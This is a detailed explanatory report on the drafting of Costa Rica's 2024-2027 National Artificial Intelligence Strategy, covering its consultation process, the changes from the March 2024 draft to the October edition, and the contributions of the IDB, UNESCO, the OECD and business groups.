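# How Costa Rica's 2024 AI strategy was drafted: consultation, international support and reception

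## What the strategy is and how it came about

Costa Rica's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, usually known by its Spanish initials, ENIA, is the government's plan for how the country should use, develop and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) between 2024 and 2027. The Ministry of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications (MICITT) wrote the strategy, launched it on 24 October 2024 and runs it. Paula Bogantes Zamora was the minister at the time, under President Rodrigo Chaves, whose term ended in May 2026.

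Explaining why the strategy was written, Bogantes told Latin Times that Costa Rica "did not have a national roadmap in this area" when the Chaves government took office. The country also had weak foundations for an AI industry. It spends less than 0.3% of its gross domestic product on research and development, against an average of about 2.7% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries to which it belongs. The strategy cites a 2021 study by the export promotion agency, PROCOMER, in which 35% of information-technology firms offered some AI service but only 1% specialised in it.

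### What the strategy contains

The general objective of MICITT's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024) is to promote the ethical, secure and responsible use, adoption and development of AI, for the benefit of citizens and without harm to them. The actions fall under seven themes, which MICITT calls axes:

1. Ethical, secure and responsible AI, including a framework of rules.
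2. Territorial articulation, meaning innovation labs, AI clusters and help for small firms outside the Greater Metropolitan Area.
3. Research, development and innovation, with pilot programmes in sectors such as farming, health and tourism.
4. Smart government, which brings AI into public services and paperwork.
5. Training, from basic schooling to postgraduate study.
6. Digital infrastructure, chiefly data centres, fibre-optic cable and 5G.
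7. International leadership, through bodies such as the OECD.

Seven guiding principles underlie the axes: peace and human dignity; human oversight; transparency and explainability; equity and non-discrimination; accountability; sustainability and well-being; and security. Under the peace principle, MICITT discourages military uses of AI, in keeping with the country's pacifist identity. Human oversight requires a medical professional to approve any AI-assisted diagnosis before the patient hears it. Under transparency, people have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system and may decide that it should not affect them. Five further principles apply throughout the strategy: gender, inclusion, data protection and intellectual property, research, and education. MICITT links the whole set to the OECD's AI Principles and UNESCO's non-binding 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial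 Intelligence.

### Who wrote it

The credits page lists Bogantes and Orlando Vega Quesada, the deputy minister for science, technology and innovation, as having general charge. It lists a technical team of three under them: Marlon Ávalos Elizondo, who directed the ministry's research, development and innovation department; Antonette Williams Barnett, who headed its planning secretariat; and Margarita Vargas Ramos, who advised the minister. The English edition names another thirteen staff. Ávalos is the only person credited with "writing and layout".

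MICITT also chose his department, which drafted the strategy, to govern it and coordinate its delivery. The ministry, which oversees the department, will write an annual progress report, and a periodic evaluation will cover results, impact and spending. This arrangement is common for such policies, but it does not require outside scrutiny.

The acknowledgements on the same page list 25 bodies, including UNESCO, development banks, business chambers, the data protection agency and the council of public university rectors. Six are units of MICITT. The list doesn't give their roles, so a body on it could have done months of paid work or attended a single meeting.

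### From the first studies to the launch

Work on AI began before Chaves took office. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to governments across the region, approved a small technical-cooperation project on AI on 14 April 2021. On 29 September, MICITT and the bank presented a Costa Rican hub of fAIr LAC, the bank's initiative for responsible AI, according to *Costa Rica will promote the responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2021), an announcement by CINDE, the investment promotion agency. Bogantes was right that no national roadmap existed, but her government inherited some of the preparation for one.

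The ministry carried out the diagnosis in the second half of 2022 with the IDB's help. It analysed the country's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, then tested the findings in two workshops with people from the public and private sectors. This account comes from the March 2024 draft of MICITT's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024), which the ministry later opened to public comment.

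In February 2023 the ministry (MICITT) held an event called "Towards an Artificial Intelligence Strategy in Costa Rica", with support from UNESCO and the National Centre for High Technology (Bustillos, Murillo and colleagues, 2024). At the event, MICITT signed a letter of commitment with UNESCO. On 2 March the press reported that the strategy should be ready in August 2023, which would make Costa Rica the first country in Central America to have one (The Tico Times, *In Central America, Costa Rica will be the first country to implement*, 2023). Centroamérica360 reported the same target date.

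The finished strategy was due in August 2023 but was launched about fourteen months late. MICITT's account of the process in the draft divides the work into five phases (a review of existing policy, planning, writing, launch and measurement), but it gives no dates for them or reason for the delay, and does not mention the August target. Several entries in the draft's bibliography are for web pages consulted on dates including 9 May, 12 May and 13 August 2023, and another is a UNESCO article of 21 September 2023. The ministry or its consultants were evidently still collecting material when the text was due and for some time afterwards. This fits a project that ran late from the start better than one that stalled after the text was finished, but it does not explain why the project was late.

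The remaining steps are easier to date:

- **Late January to early February 2024:** about a hundred people reviewed the strategy in validation workshops.
- **12 March 2024:** the ministry completed the draft for consultation, which already took in comments from its own vice-ministry for science.
- **22 March 2024:** MICITT opened the public consultation, a date recorded in SUTEL's *Acuerdo 024-011-2024* (2024), a formal decision of the telecommunications regulator.
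- **23 August 2024:** this date appears on the cover of the published strategy, beside the label "version 2.6".
- **24 October 2024:** MICITT launched the strategy. The credits page calls the same text "version 1.0", presumably because it was the first public edition.
- **3 February 2025:** the English edition followed.

Five months therefore separate the start of the consultation from version 2.6, and another two separate version 2.6 from the launch.

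### Laws, decrees, directives and strategies

A government can set out its aims in several kinds of document, which differ in whom they bind. In Costa Rica, the constitution and the 1978 General Law of Public Administration set the main distinctions.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The Legislative Assembly | Everyone: citizens, companies and public bodies |
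| Executive decree | The president and the responsible minister | The executive branch, and private parties where the decree fills in the detail of a law |
| Directive (*directriz*) | The president and the responsible minister | Public bodies that the executive has power to direct |
| Strategy | Usually a ministry | Nobody, unless another instrument gives it force |

Laws and decrees differ most sharply on penalties, because only a law can create a fine or another punishment. Only a law can restrict constitutional rights, too. A decree can spell out how an existing law works in practice, and companies must then follow it, as with the regulations under the consumer protection law. But a minister could not use a decree to fine companies for a kind of AI system that no law mentions.

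A directive has a narrower reach. It gives public bodies goals and the general means of pursuing them, but leaves individual decisions to those bodies. It does not apply to private companies. Its force also varies within the state, because the constitution gives municipalities, public universities and the social security fund different degrees of self-government. This matters especially for AI policy because the social security fund holds the country's digital health records and the universities do much of its AI research and teaching.

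The strategy sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, an idea MICITT borrowed from the European Union's AI Act. At the top are "unacceptable" systems, such as social scoring and mass facial recognition for surveillance, and the strategy calls for prohibiting their development or use in Costa Rica. High-risk systems in areas such as health and justice would need an impact assessment before use, human oversight and audits by third parties. Unlike the AI Act, the strategy is not binding law, so a company in Costa Rica that ignored these measures would break no rule unless its conduct also fell under an existing statute, such as Law 8968 of 2011, which protects personal data.

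In the chapter on what the strategy needs to work, MICITT wrote that Costa Rica still had to create specific regulations, decrees and guidelines for AI. Decrees would set guidelines for public administration, education and health, and would serve as a guide for the private sector. The ministry also linked the risk framework to a legal instrument, Executive Decree 44507-MICITT, which gives official status to a National Digital Technologies Code. The link is loose, however, because the strategy leaves the code's scope to be defined in the code itself.

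The telecommunications regulator, SUTEL, had read the March draft in much the same way. In the *Informe sobre la propuesta de Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024), SUTEL's competition department concluded that the draft was a guide for decisions, not a proposal for regulation. The staff set aside their standard method for assessing new rules because the text had too few specific provisions to assess. They advised the government to settle the legal character of each later instrument and to identify those that would need the rank of law. The final text is open to the same reading because it has an ISBN and a version number at the front, but no decree number.

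Officials have not always described the strategy so modestly. In slides from February 2025, *IA como catalizador de oportunidades*, Ávalos called it an instrument of public policy, which matches its form. A year later, in *Gobernar la IA para acelerar el desarrollo sostenible*, the minister and the UN's resident coordinator in Costa Rica, Bogantes Zamora and Salazar, went further and called it "una directriz" that runs through the whole apparatus of the state. In everyday Spanish the word can mean just a guideline, and on a slide it probably does. Its legal sense would make this a much stronger claim, which the published text does not support. Binding rules for private companies would need a law, and deputies already had AI bills before them, including bill 23.771, which appears in *Comunicación de acuerdo* (2025), a decision of the Costa Rica Institute of Technology (TEC).

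### The evidence on the drafting

Most of what is known about the drafting comes from MICITT, and the most useful document is the March 2024 draft, which has a chapter on method and a summary of the validation workshops. The October edition has neither. MICITT presents it as a simplified version and refers readers to its website for the full one. The simplified text states that the public sector, business, academia and civil society validated the strategy, but doesn't explain how. MICITT also issued the *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Costa Rica 2024-2027* (2025), a table of actions, targets and responsible bodies dated March 2025, and revised it that August. Both versions of the plan show what the ministry set out to do after the launch, but add little about how it reached the text of the strategy.

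SUTEL's two documents are a different sort of evidence, because an outside body wrote them at the time and for its own purposes. A reader who also has the draft can use them to check whether a particular request made it into the final strategy. But their scope is limited, because SUTEL wrote as the competition authority for telecommunications and had no reason to comment on, say, schools or the courts.

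The partners' records are useful for dates and funding. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) has published its project page and a procurement notice, *Support for the guiding framework for the responsible and ethical use*, for a consultant to prepare the diagnosis and identify priorities. Neither can show how much of the consultant's work made it into the strategy. The entry in the OECD's policy database, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2025), is the government's own description of its strategy, not an independent account, because Costa Rica's national contact point supplied it in July 2025.

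The Tico Times and Centroamérica360 both give the August 2023 target, but they were reporting the same announcement by MICITT and UNESCO, so they count as one piece of evidence. It is still strong evidence that the ministry and UNESCO let the date circulate, which is enough for the fourteen-month comparison.

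## What the drafts and written comments show about the consultation

The ministry consulted representatives of each sector while planning the strategy, about a hundred workshop participants in early 2024, and the general public from March. The March draft and SUTEL's written opinion (2024) show some of what the people consulted wanted.

### How the ministry organised the drafting

Three of the five phases described in the draft concern the writing of the strategy. In the first, policy review, MICITT mapped the bodies, plans and laws relevant to AI and, with support from the Inter-American Development Bank, studied other countries' AI strategies. The reference texts MICITT listed for this phase range from the 1943 Labour Code to a 2023 Vatican road map on the ethics of disruptive technologies. The list omits Law 8968, the data protection law, although the draft cites it several times elsewhere.

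The ministry settled the national priorities and themes in the planning phase. The writing phase was meant to produce the strategy, an action plan, and a timetable of commitments. It also included the validation workshops, and the ministry planned to make further changes after a public consultation.

An expert committee on AI took part in extra reviews during the planning phase, and the ministry "formed" an expert committee to review the text during the writing phase. These may be the same committee. MICITT named none of the members in the draft, and the credits of its October edition list only the ministry's own staff. This is a serious gap, because without names nobody outside the ministry can judge what the experts knew, whether any of them worked for companies that sell AI, or what they changed.

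### The validation workshops

The workshops took place in person over about two weeks, with participants from the public sector, business, academia, civil society and international organisations. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Christian Democrats, and the Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture (IICA) supported the meetings. The ministry didn't publish a breakdown by sector with its summary, so the hundred participants could have been evenly spread across sectors or mostly officials.

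MICITT introduced the results as "opportunities and strengths" of the strategy, but many of them are requests for things it lacked:

- **A flexible legal framework.** Participants wanted rules that look ahead and pay special attention to vulnerable groups. They also thought that the Legislative Assembly, as well as the public, needed to understand AI better.
- **A stronger data protection agency.** The agency, PRODHAB, needed more capacity and technical skill to support the strategy. Participants also wanted common protocols for handling sensitive databases.
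- **A national technical committee on AI.** The proposal comes just after a mention of INTECO, the national standards institute, so participants may have had in mind a committee that writes technical standards, not one that steers policy.
- **Evaluation by oversight bodies**, so that the verdict on the strategy would be objective.
- **An adequate budget and trained staff**, along with a readiness to take difficult political decisions.
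- **A detailed action plan** with clear objectives, responsibilities and indicators of success. In the session on training, participants also asked for lines of action that were "clear and realistic".

Other remarks were about the country more than the document. Participants in the session on infrastructure said that the region lacked the capacity to host AI models and tended to use the technology rather than build its own. They also asked how Costa Rica should manage data held on supercomputers abroad. In the session on government, people discussed civil servants' fear of losing their jobs. The summary of that session calls for retraining and for mental health support during the transition. Participants also saw missing data, and the lack of open data in some institutions, as one of the biggest obstacles to better public services.

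Most of these comments are doubts about whether the state could carry out the strategy, and few participants seem to have objected to its aims. But the ministry wrote the summary, which attributes no remark to a person or sector and records no disagreement among participants. It is hard to believe that a hundred people from five sectors never disagreed. The ministry does deserve credit for keeping so many unflattering comments.

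Some of the requests concerned problems the ministry had already identified. In its late 2022 diagnosis, it had concluded that the data protection law, Law 8968, lacked the penalties needed to deal with misuse of personal data, and that a bill to reform the law contained ambiguities, omissions and contradictions.

It is harder to tell what the workshops changed. The title page of the March draft mentions comments from the vice-ministry for science, but none from the workshops. The draft assigns each expected result a responsible body and a target year, as participants wanted, but the January text may have done so too. Settling this would require comparing the draft with the version that participants read.

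### The public comment period

MICITT opened the public consultation on 22 March 2024, the Friday before Holy Week, when much of Costa Rica is on holiday. The October edition of the strategy does not give the closing date, the number of comments or the ministry's replies to them, though MICITT may have released these separately.

Judging from SUTEL's decision, the deadline was probably 11 April or soon after, about three weeks after the consultation opened. The regulator's governing council was not properly constituted in April, so its president, Cinthya Arias Leitón, sent the staff report to the ministry on 11 April without waiting for a vote. The council later explained that she did this to answer the consultation in time. The three weeks included Holy Week, which left little time to read a technical draft of more than 60 pages and agree on a reply, especially for a small organisation.

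The regulator replied by official letter. That shows how one public body took part, but not what channel the ministry offered to ordinary citizens.

### SUTEL's opinion

The council ratified the report unanimously on 22 May and notified the ministry on 29 May. The law lets SUTEL issue opinions on competition, but they don't bind the government, so MICITT could ignore this one. The staff were supportive overall, and most of their criticism was about omissions.

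They wanted the ministry to add four principles from the General Telecommunications Law, each attached to a principle already in the draft:

- **Non-discrimination**, attached to equality. Later rules should treat all firms alike, and companies should have less room to use AI for anticompetitive practices.
- **Publicity**, attached to transparency. The public and private bodies concerned should have a part in the making of rules.
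- **Benefit to the user**, attached to human dignity. Policy should take account of people's rights and interests as consumers.
- **Effective competition**, attached to the protection of intellectual property. A market needs both if new technology is to spread.

For the first three, the regulator argued that the addition would leave the strategy's objective unchanged. That makes them easy to accept but gives little reason to accept them. The case for effective competition is stronger because intellectual property rights work by keeping rivals out, and the draft promised to protect software, patentable inventions and the databases used to train AI systems. It offset this only with a general phrase about balancing the rights and responsibilities of the parties.

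SUTEL also asked to be named in the list of relevant actors. The draft mentioned only "autonomous entities", even though the ministry counted telecommunications networks among the technologies AI depends on. For the same reason, the regulator wanted the ministry to invite bodies like itself to discuss the ethical and legal framework before adopting it.

The regulator's warning about anticompetitive uses concerned calls for proposals, due by 2025, to help companies bring AI into their value chains. The regulator feared that firms might use AI to engage in anticompetitive practices or to raise barriers against competitors with smaller market shares. It gave no examples, but a common one in competition law is pricing software that keeps rivals' prices high without any agreement between them. The regulator also warned that AI adoption could widen the digital divide.

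Finally, the staff recommended six guidelines for any future regulation, including that rules should be flexible, give legal certainty, favour innovation and avoid giving any competitor an advantage. The ministry could follow this advice later without changing the strategy, so the October text does not show whether the ministry accepted it.

### What changed between March and October

MICITT rewrote much of the strategy after the consultation, including the definition of AI. In March, it defined AI as a set of technologies that allow machines to imitate human intelligence, wording adapted from a 2021 report by a regional network of digital government agencies. In October, it adopted the OECD's definition, which describes a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD's definition is a better basis for rules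 because it is easier to establish what a system does with its inputs than whether it imitates intelligence.

The draft's six guiding principles became seven, plus five that apply throughout. The ministry kept human dignity, equality, human oversight and transparency, some under longer names, and moved confidentiality and intellectual property to the group of five. It added peace to the principle on dignity and introduced separate principles on accountability, sustainability and security.

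The October text also dropped a national priority, using AI to reduce the fiscal deficit, which the March draft had linked to the objective of training the population, apparently by mistake. A priority on better public services and decisions replaced it, with a matching objective. The change may have reassured civil servants worried about their jobs, though it may equally have been made to fix a muddled chapter. The March draft had other signs of haste. In a passage on employment, the ministry referred to "our results" on workers in the United States, although it had not done the study. The phrase seems to come from one of the research papers cited beside it, and the October text corrects it.

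Both versions have seven axes, but two of them differ. The ministry removed the separate axes on the availability, privacy and security of data and on institutions, rules and collaborative governance, and replaced them with axes on research and innovation and on international leadership. The data axis had only one expected result, but the workshop requests for a stronger data protection agency, a technical committee and outside evaluation had all come up under the two removed axes.

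The chapter on risk is the largest addition. The March version listed five kinds of risk, such as misuse of personal data and uneven effects on employment, and included a general commitment to monitor them. The October version listed fifteen risks and included criteria for assessing a system and the four risk levels with their measures. It also assigned new tasks to the National Digital Government Agency and MICITT's cybersecurity directorate.

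The ministry notes in this chapter that the European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, so it must have finished the passage after that date. People who replied to the consultation in the spring therefore could not comment on the part of the strategy that most resembles regulation, including the proposed bans and the audits for high-risk systems. The ministry may have shown the chapter to selected partners over the summer, but the October edition records no second round of public comment.

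The list of actors changed less, and both versions cover the public sector, business, academia, civil society and international organisations. The draft's civil society table listed only local non-governmental organisations and community groups, without naming any.

### Which requests the ministry met

The table compares the main requests with the October text. It leaves aside the action plan that followed in 2025.

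| Request | Source | October text |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible legal framework | Workshops | Partly met: the risk framework is open to constant revision, but binding rules are still to come |
| Attention to vulnerable groups | Workshops | Met: new passages on women, children, older people and people with disabilities |
| Attention to AI's environmental impact | Workshops | Met: a principle on sustainability and a criterion for assessing risk |
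| Stronger data protection agency | Workshops | No plan in the main text |
| National technical committee | Workshops | Absent from the main text |
| Evaluation by oversight bodies | Workshops | Not met: no role for them in the evaluation |
| Adequate budget | Workshops | Accepted in principle, with no amount |
| Action plan with indicators | Workshops | Left to a separate document |
| Non-discrimination | SUTEL | Met in name only |
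| Publicity, benefit to the user, effective competition | SUTEL | Absent from the principles |
| SUTEL as a relevant actor | SUTEL | Doubtful: missing from the acknowledgements and the list of acronyms |
| Safeguards against anticompetitive uses | SUTEL | Help for small firms, but no safeguards in the main text |

The ministry added long passages about groups that the draft had barely mentioned, but it did not adopt the proposals for outside evaluation or a technical committee, which would have given people outside the ministry a formal role.

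The October text gives outsiders a smaller role in governance than the March draft did. In March, MICITT proposed an executive committee chaired by the ministry, with seats for business, academia, civil society and education. It also proposed regional working groups that would include local governments, companies and universities. The October chapter on management mentions neither and only requires the ministry to work closely with other sectors. The committee may still appear in the full version of the strategy, since the October edition is a simplified one. If it doesn't, the groups that the ministry consulted lost the guaranteed place in running the strategy that the draft had offered them, and lost it after the consultation had ended.

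A change that matches a request may not have been caused by it. "Non-discrimination" now appears in the name of a guiding principle, as SUTEL wanted, but SUTEL was concerned with equal treatment of companies, and the principle is about people's age, ethnicity, gender, religion and income. UNESCO is a likelier source for the wording, because the ministry's March draft had already linked its equality principle to UNESCO's language on equity and non-discrimination.

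The passage on mobile networks is another example. The October version has much more on how AI can manage radio spectrum and detect illicit traffic, but the telecommunications regulator's council did not request this material in its decision. The ministry's own vice-ministry for telecommunications, which is listed in the acknowledgements, could have supplied it.

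## What international bodies and business groups contributed

Outside organisations contributed to the strategy well before the ministry invited comments on a draft. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) has left the clearest record, because it publishes each project's budget and list of documents.

### The Inter-American Development Bank's studies

In April 2021, the Inter-American Development Bank approved an AI project, numbered CR-T1242, with a budget of US$115,000. The bank provided a grant of US$100,000, and Costa Rica's share was US$15,000. The project was meant to produce a road map towards a "guiding framework" for the responsible and ethical use of AI, which would also help the country define its AI policy and train the people most important to it.

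A budget of that size pays for a few consultancies. One Inter-American Development Bank contract, *Marco orientador del uso ético de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica*, was for the ethical framework. Another, *Construcción del diagnóstico y la identificación de prioridades para la Estrategia Nacional*, was for a diagnosis and a choice of priorities for the strategy itself. The project page lists a publication of 16 November 2021 on why Costa Rica needed an ethical framework, and a final report of 6 March 2023. The project therefore seems to have ended about a year before MICITT finished the consultation draft.

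The diagnosis of late 2022 takes up a long chapter of that draft. MICITT listed stable public policy, software exports and a reputation as a base for technology companies among the country's strengths. The weaknesses were low spending on research, too few specialists and laboratories, slow progress on 5G, and poor data. The threats included job losses, gaps in data protection, a belief among officials that spending on AI was unnecessary, and cyberattacks. In April 2022, attackers had disabled much of the government's computing and demanded US$20 million, and MICITT was one of about thirty public bodies affected.

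Some of the evidence came from the bank's research. A 2020 IDB study by Ricardo Monge-González and colleagues estimated the return on research and development in Costa Rica at 34%, but found that the country spent only 0.37% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on it. They thought 2.5% would be closer to the best level. They also criticised the state's innovation incentives for favouring small firms and doing little for exporters. MICITT repeated this criticism in the draft but did not act on it in the October text, which promises help for small and medium-sized firms in particular.

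MICITT mentions only the public and private sectors as participants in the two workshops that checked this diagnosis, although universities and civil society joined the validation workshops in 2024. Business therefore had an early chance to correct the description of the country's problems, which universities and civil society may not have had. The ministry also kept adding to the chapter, which cites a 2023 OECD report.

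The October edition has a much shorter version of this analysis, but keeps the main opportunities, such as using digital health records to prevent chronic disease, and the worry that officials will see AI as a waste of money. The bank's contribution is easier to trace in the final text than any other partner's, but it mostly describes Costa Rica.

### UNESCO's letter and its Recommendation

UNESCO became a formal partner in February 2023, at the event where MICITT signed the letter of commitment. The Tico Times reported that the Ministry of Health, the National Centre for High Technology, the IDB and its fAIr LAC initiative also attended, but it did not mention any business chamber.

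The press reported that MICITT and UNESCO had jointly promised to develop a national AI policy, hold workshops and identify AI projects, and Centroamérica360 gave a similar account. Neither report specifies how the two would divide the work, so it is unclear who was to run or pay for the workshops. Bogantes separately promised that Costa Rica would join a network of early adopters of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

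In the March draft, MICITT linked five of its six guiding principles to UNESCO's Recommendation, all except the protection of intellectual property. The principle on human oversight draws on it most. Citing UNESCO, the ministry wrote that critical decisions, above all those of life or death, should not be assigned to AI. In the October edition, MICITT wrote that such decisions can never be "fully delegated" to AI, which is a little weaker because it allows partial delegation. The ministry also replaced most of the references under individual principles with a general acknowledgement of UNESCO and the OECD at the start of the chapter.

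This shows that the drafters used a published standard, which any government can do without help, but not that UNESCO's staff wrote or edited any of the strategy. The draft's bibliography also lists a UNESCO article from September 2023, *Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica*, but that doesn't show that UNESCO's staff took part either. MICITT appears to cite the article only once, for the general statement that Costa Rica had committed itself to using AI in line with ethical principles.

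### How UNESCO's readiness assessment works

UNESCO also offers governments a more demanding kind of help, the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which is used to measure how ready a country is to apply the Recommendation. Member states had asked for such a tool, and UNESCO launched it at a forum in Prague on 13 December 2022, about two months before the event in Costa Rica.

The staff of UNESCO developed the method with a group of outside experts, who helped them turn the broad terms of the Recommendation into things that a country can count or describe. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* groups its questions under five dimensions. The examples here give an idea of what each one covers:

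- **Legal and regulatory:** does the country have an AI strategy, a data protection law and a law on access to public information?
- **Social and cultural:** do women and men have equal access to the internet, and does the public trust AI?
- **Economic:** how many people work in AI, and how much do companies invest in it?
- **Scientific and educational:** how much does the country spend on research, and do its universities teach the ethics of AI?
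- **Technological and infrastructural:** how good are its internet connections, computing capacity and official statistics?

The answers are either figures or descriptions, such as an account of how well a law works in practice. A team in the country collects the answers, consults officials, experts and the public, and writes a report with recommendations.

Chile was the first country to complete the assessment. UNESCO worked on it for a year with the Chilean government and a consultancy called Foresight. In addition to using the questionnaire, they consulted more than 300 people, including AI experts, civil society representatives and members of the public. Chile already had a national AI policy, and the assessment was meant to guide its revision.

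According to indicelatam.cl, the website of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, the final report advised Chile to prioritise laws on data protection and cybersecurity, draw up AI strategies for municipalities and retrain workers. It also proposed a specialised body to oversee AI policy. Participants in Costa Rica's validation workshops had made some similar requests, including a stronger data protection agency and a national technical committee. Unlike those requests, Chile's recommendations are in a public report, so anyone can compare them with what the government does next.

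Two of Costa Rica's neighbours, Guatemala and El Salvador, also have such reports. *Reporte del Estadio de Preparacion para la Inteligencia Artificial Guatemala* (2026) lists Flores and Guridi as its main authors, and Guatemala's national science secretariat organised public consultations in person and online. UNESCO prepared El Salvador's report with the country's national AI agency (Digital Watch, *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*).

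### Whether Costa Rica carried one out

It is unclear whether Costa Rica has been through the same process. According to press reports, the letter of February 2023 included promises about a policy, workshops and projects, but a government can make those promises without filling in UNESCO's questionnaire.

The March draft is evidence that no assessment had been completed by then. In the chapter on method, MICITT credited the IDB's consultancies and listed the Recommendation among its reference texts, but it did not mention a finished RAM, which would have belonged in that chapter and strengthened it. An assessment may still have been under way at the time or begun later. Bustillos Ortega and colleagues note that by June 2024 UNESCO's advice on AI governance drew on assessments in more than fifty countries.

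UN officials have made larger claims. Allegra Baiocchi, then the UN's resident coordinator in Costa Rica, said the government had developed the strategy with the support of the UN's country team, according to Pressenza. Her successor, Salazar Canelos, went further in July 2026. He wrote in *What AI Could Mean for Learning, Farming, Healthcare and Jobs* that the UN was supporting national policy through assessments of the country's AI readiness, and that these had "informed the national AI strategy". He did not name the assessments or say when they took place.

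The UN Development Programme's Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA) cannot have informed the strategy, which MICITT published in October 2024. The programme carried out AILA in Costa Rica after the strategy's launch, and the final report was still awaited in April 2026. In their 2026 slides, Salazar and Bogantes describe AILA as a modular diagnosis of a country's AI ecosystem, meaning that it examines separate parts of the system in turn.

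The coordinator may have meant an earlier assessment, such as a RAM whose results MICITT saw before the launch, or he may have meant AILA and used "the strategy" loosely for the work of carrying it out. The second reading seems more likely, because he put the sentence among examples of the UN's current work, just after describing its AI road map for 2025–2027. Either way, he heads the UN's team and was describing the UN's own usefulness, so his statement needs support from a dated report, and he did not cite one.

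### CAF and the OECD

CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, also backed the plan that MICITT and UNESCO announced in 2023. The press accounts say that it would support the strategy, but not how much money or what work it would contribute. The Tico Times does not list CAF among those who attended the event, although this may mean only that it sent nobody that day.

CAF's research is easier to find in the strategy than its money. MICITT cited a 2021 CAF study of data and AI in the public sector at several points in the March draft. It drew three uses of AI in government from the study: making better policy, designing services around their users, and managing public money, including detecting fraud. The ministry also cited CAF for its list of five risks. By the ministry's account, CAF carried out the study with the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and two companies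 that sell technology to governments, Microsoft and the telecommunications company Telefónica.

The OECD's influence grew between the two versions. Besides the OECD's definition of AI, MICITT adopted its model of an AI system's life cycle, which runs from design through testing and deployment to operation and monitoring. The ministry's principles apply at every stage, so developers remain accountable for following them after release. MICITT also says the OECD's recommendations inspired its "human-centred" approach, and presents the OECD's committee on AI governance as a place where Costa Rica can influence other countries.

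Some of the OECD material was less relevant. In March, the ministry had supported its priority on reducing the fiscal deficit with a long quotation from a 2021 OECD note on Costa Rica's public finances. The quoted reforms were stronger competition rules, less red tape and more early childhood education, and AI was not among them. The ministry later dropped both the priority and the quotation.

The ministry thanks the OECD but does not describe any comments from it. As a member, Costa Rica has good reasons to follow OECD standards whether or not the organisation's staff read a draft.

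### The business groups on the list of thanks

The 25 bodies that MICITT thanks in the October edition fall into five groups.

| Group | Bodies thanked |
|---|---|
| International organisations and development banks | IDB, fAIr LAC, CAF, UNESCO, OECD, Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture |
| Business and professional groups | Chamber of Information and Communication Technologies (CAMTIC), Infocommunication and Technology Chamber (Infocom), Chamber of Industries, Cybersec Cluster, College of Professionals in Informatics and Computing |
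| Costa Rican public bodies outside the ministry | Data protection agency, Central Bank, National Council of Rectors, innovation and research promotion agency |
| Foundations, standards and academic bodies | Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Paniamor Foundation, INTECO, University for Peace |
| Parts of MICITT | Vice-ministry for telecommunications, four directorates, international cooperation unit |

Technology is heavily represented among the business groups. CAMTIC and Infocom represent technology and telecommunications companies, and the Cybersec Cluster represents the cybersecurity industry. The College of Professionals in Informatics and Computing is the professional body for computing workers. Only the Chamber of Industries represents mainly companies that would buy AI systems. There is no chamber for farming or tourism, although MICITT names both as sectors for pilot programmes. There is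 also no trade union, although both versions discuss job losses.

Neither version records what any of the chambers asked for. The ministry's summary of the validation workshops does not attribute comments, so a request for flexible rules, for example, could have come from a company or a university lawyer. A written submission from CAMTIC or Infocom, like SUTEL's, would be better evidence.

The strategy's content gives only weak hints about how much the business chambers influenced it. Business would have welcomed the promises of funding, training and controlled settings for experiments. But companies that sell high-risk systems would bear much of the cost of the third-party audits in the new chapter on risk, if those became law. It is therefore hard to argue that the chambers controlled the text, though they may have softened it or chosen not to object to non-binding measures.

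The influence of the Paniamor Foundation, which works for children's rights, is similarly hard to establish. The October edition has a new passage on children and adolescents, covering their personal data and their exposure to harmful content. This passage could plausibly have come from Paniamor, but also from the workshops, UNESCO or the ministry's own staff.

### Company research in the strategy

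MICITT also drew on companies' published research. Most prominently, it used a 2019 Microsoft forecast in the March draft to explain what AI could do for business productivity. Microsoft forecast that Costa Rica's economy would grow by an average of 3.5% a year until 2030 without AI, and that annual growth could reach between 5.6% and 7.8% with it, depending on how widely the country adopted the technology.

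After ten years, an economy growing 3.5% a year is about 41% larger. At 5.6% it is about 72% larger, and at 7.8% it more than doubles. Microsoft sells AI and cloud services, so it had an interest in a forecast that linked rapid adoption to faster growth. MICITT did not explain the assumptions behind the figures or compare them with the country's growth since 2019.

The ministry also misreported the figures. Later in the same draft, it wrote that AI was expected to raise GDP by 7.8%, which presents a yearly growth rate as a single increase and greatly understates the forecast. The mistake probably began with Microsoft, because the headline of its press release, which MICITT lists in its bibliography, also refers to increasing GDP by up to 7.8%. In the English text of the October edition, MICITT describes AI as boosting GDP growth "by up to 7.8% annually", which, taken literally, would mean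 growth of more than 11% a year.

The ministry added more company research in October. It cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which more than 70% of Costa Rica's small and medium-sized firms were investing in AI or planned to, and productivity had risen by an average of 36%. The strategy does not give the number of firms surveyed or the method used to measure productivity. The result is surprising given PROCOMER's finding, also cited in the strategy, that only 1% of information-technology firms specialised in AI, though a company can use AI without specialising in it.

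Consultancies supplied many of the global figures. MICITT quotes PwC's estimate that AI will add US$15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. It also cites a projection by Grand View Research, a market research company, that AI will "contribute" about US$1.8 trillion by the same year. The second figure is nearly nine times smaller because it measures the size of the AI market, as the ministry writes on the next page, rather than AI's effect on the whole economy.

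The ministry also used company research to describe the risks of AI. In March it used a McKinsey article to explain how AI can expose personal data, with the example of a patient whose name is removed from one part of a medical record but left in the notes. It presented the growth forecasts alongside academic work on unemployment and falling wages, including Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that 47% of jobs in the United States could disappear.

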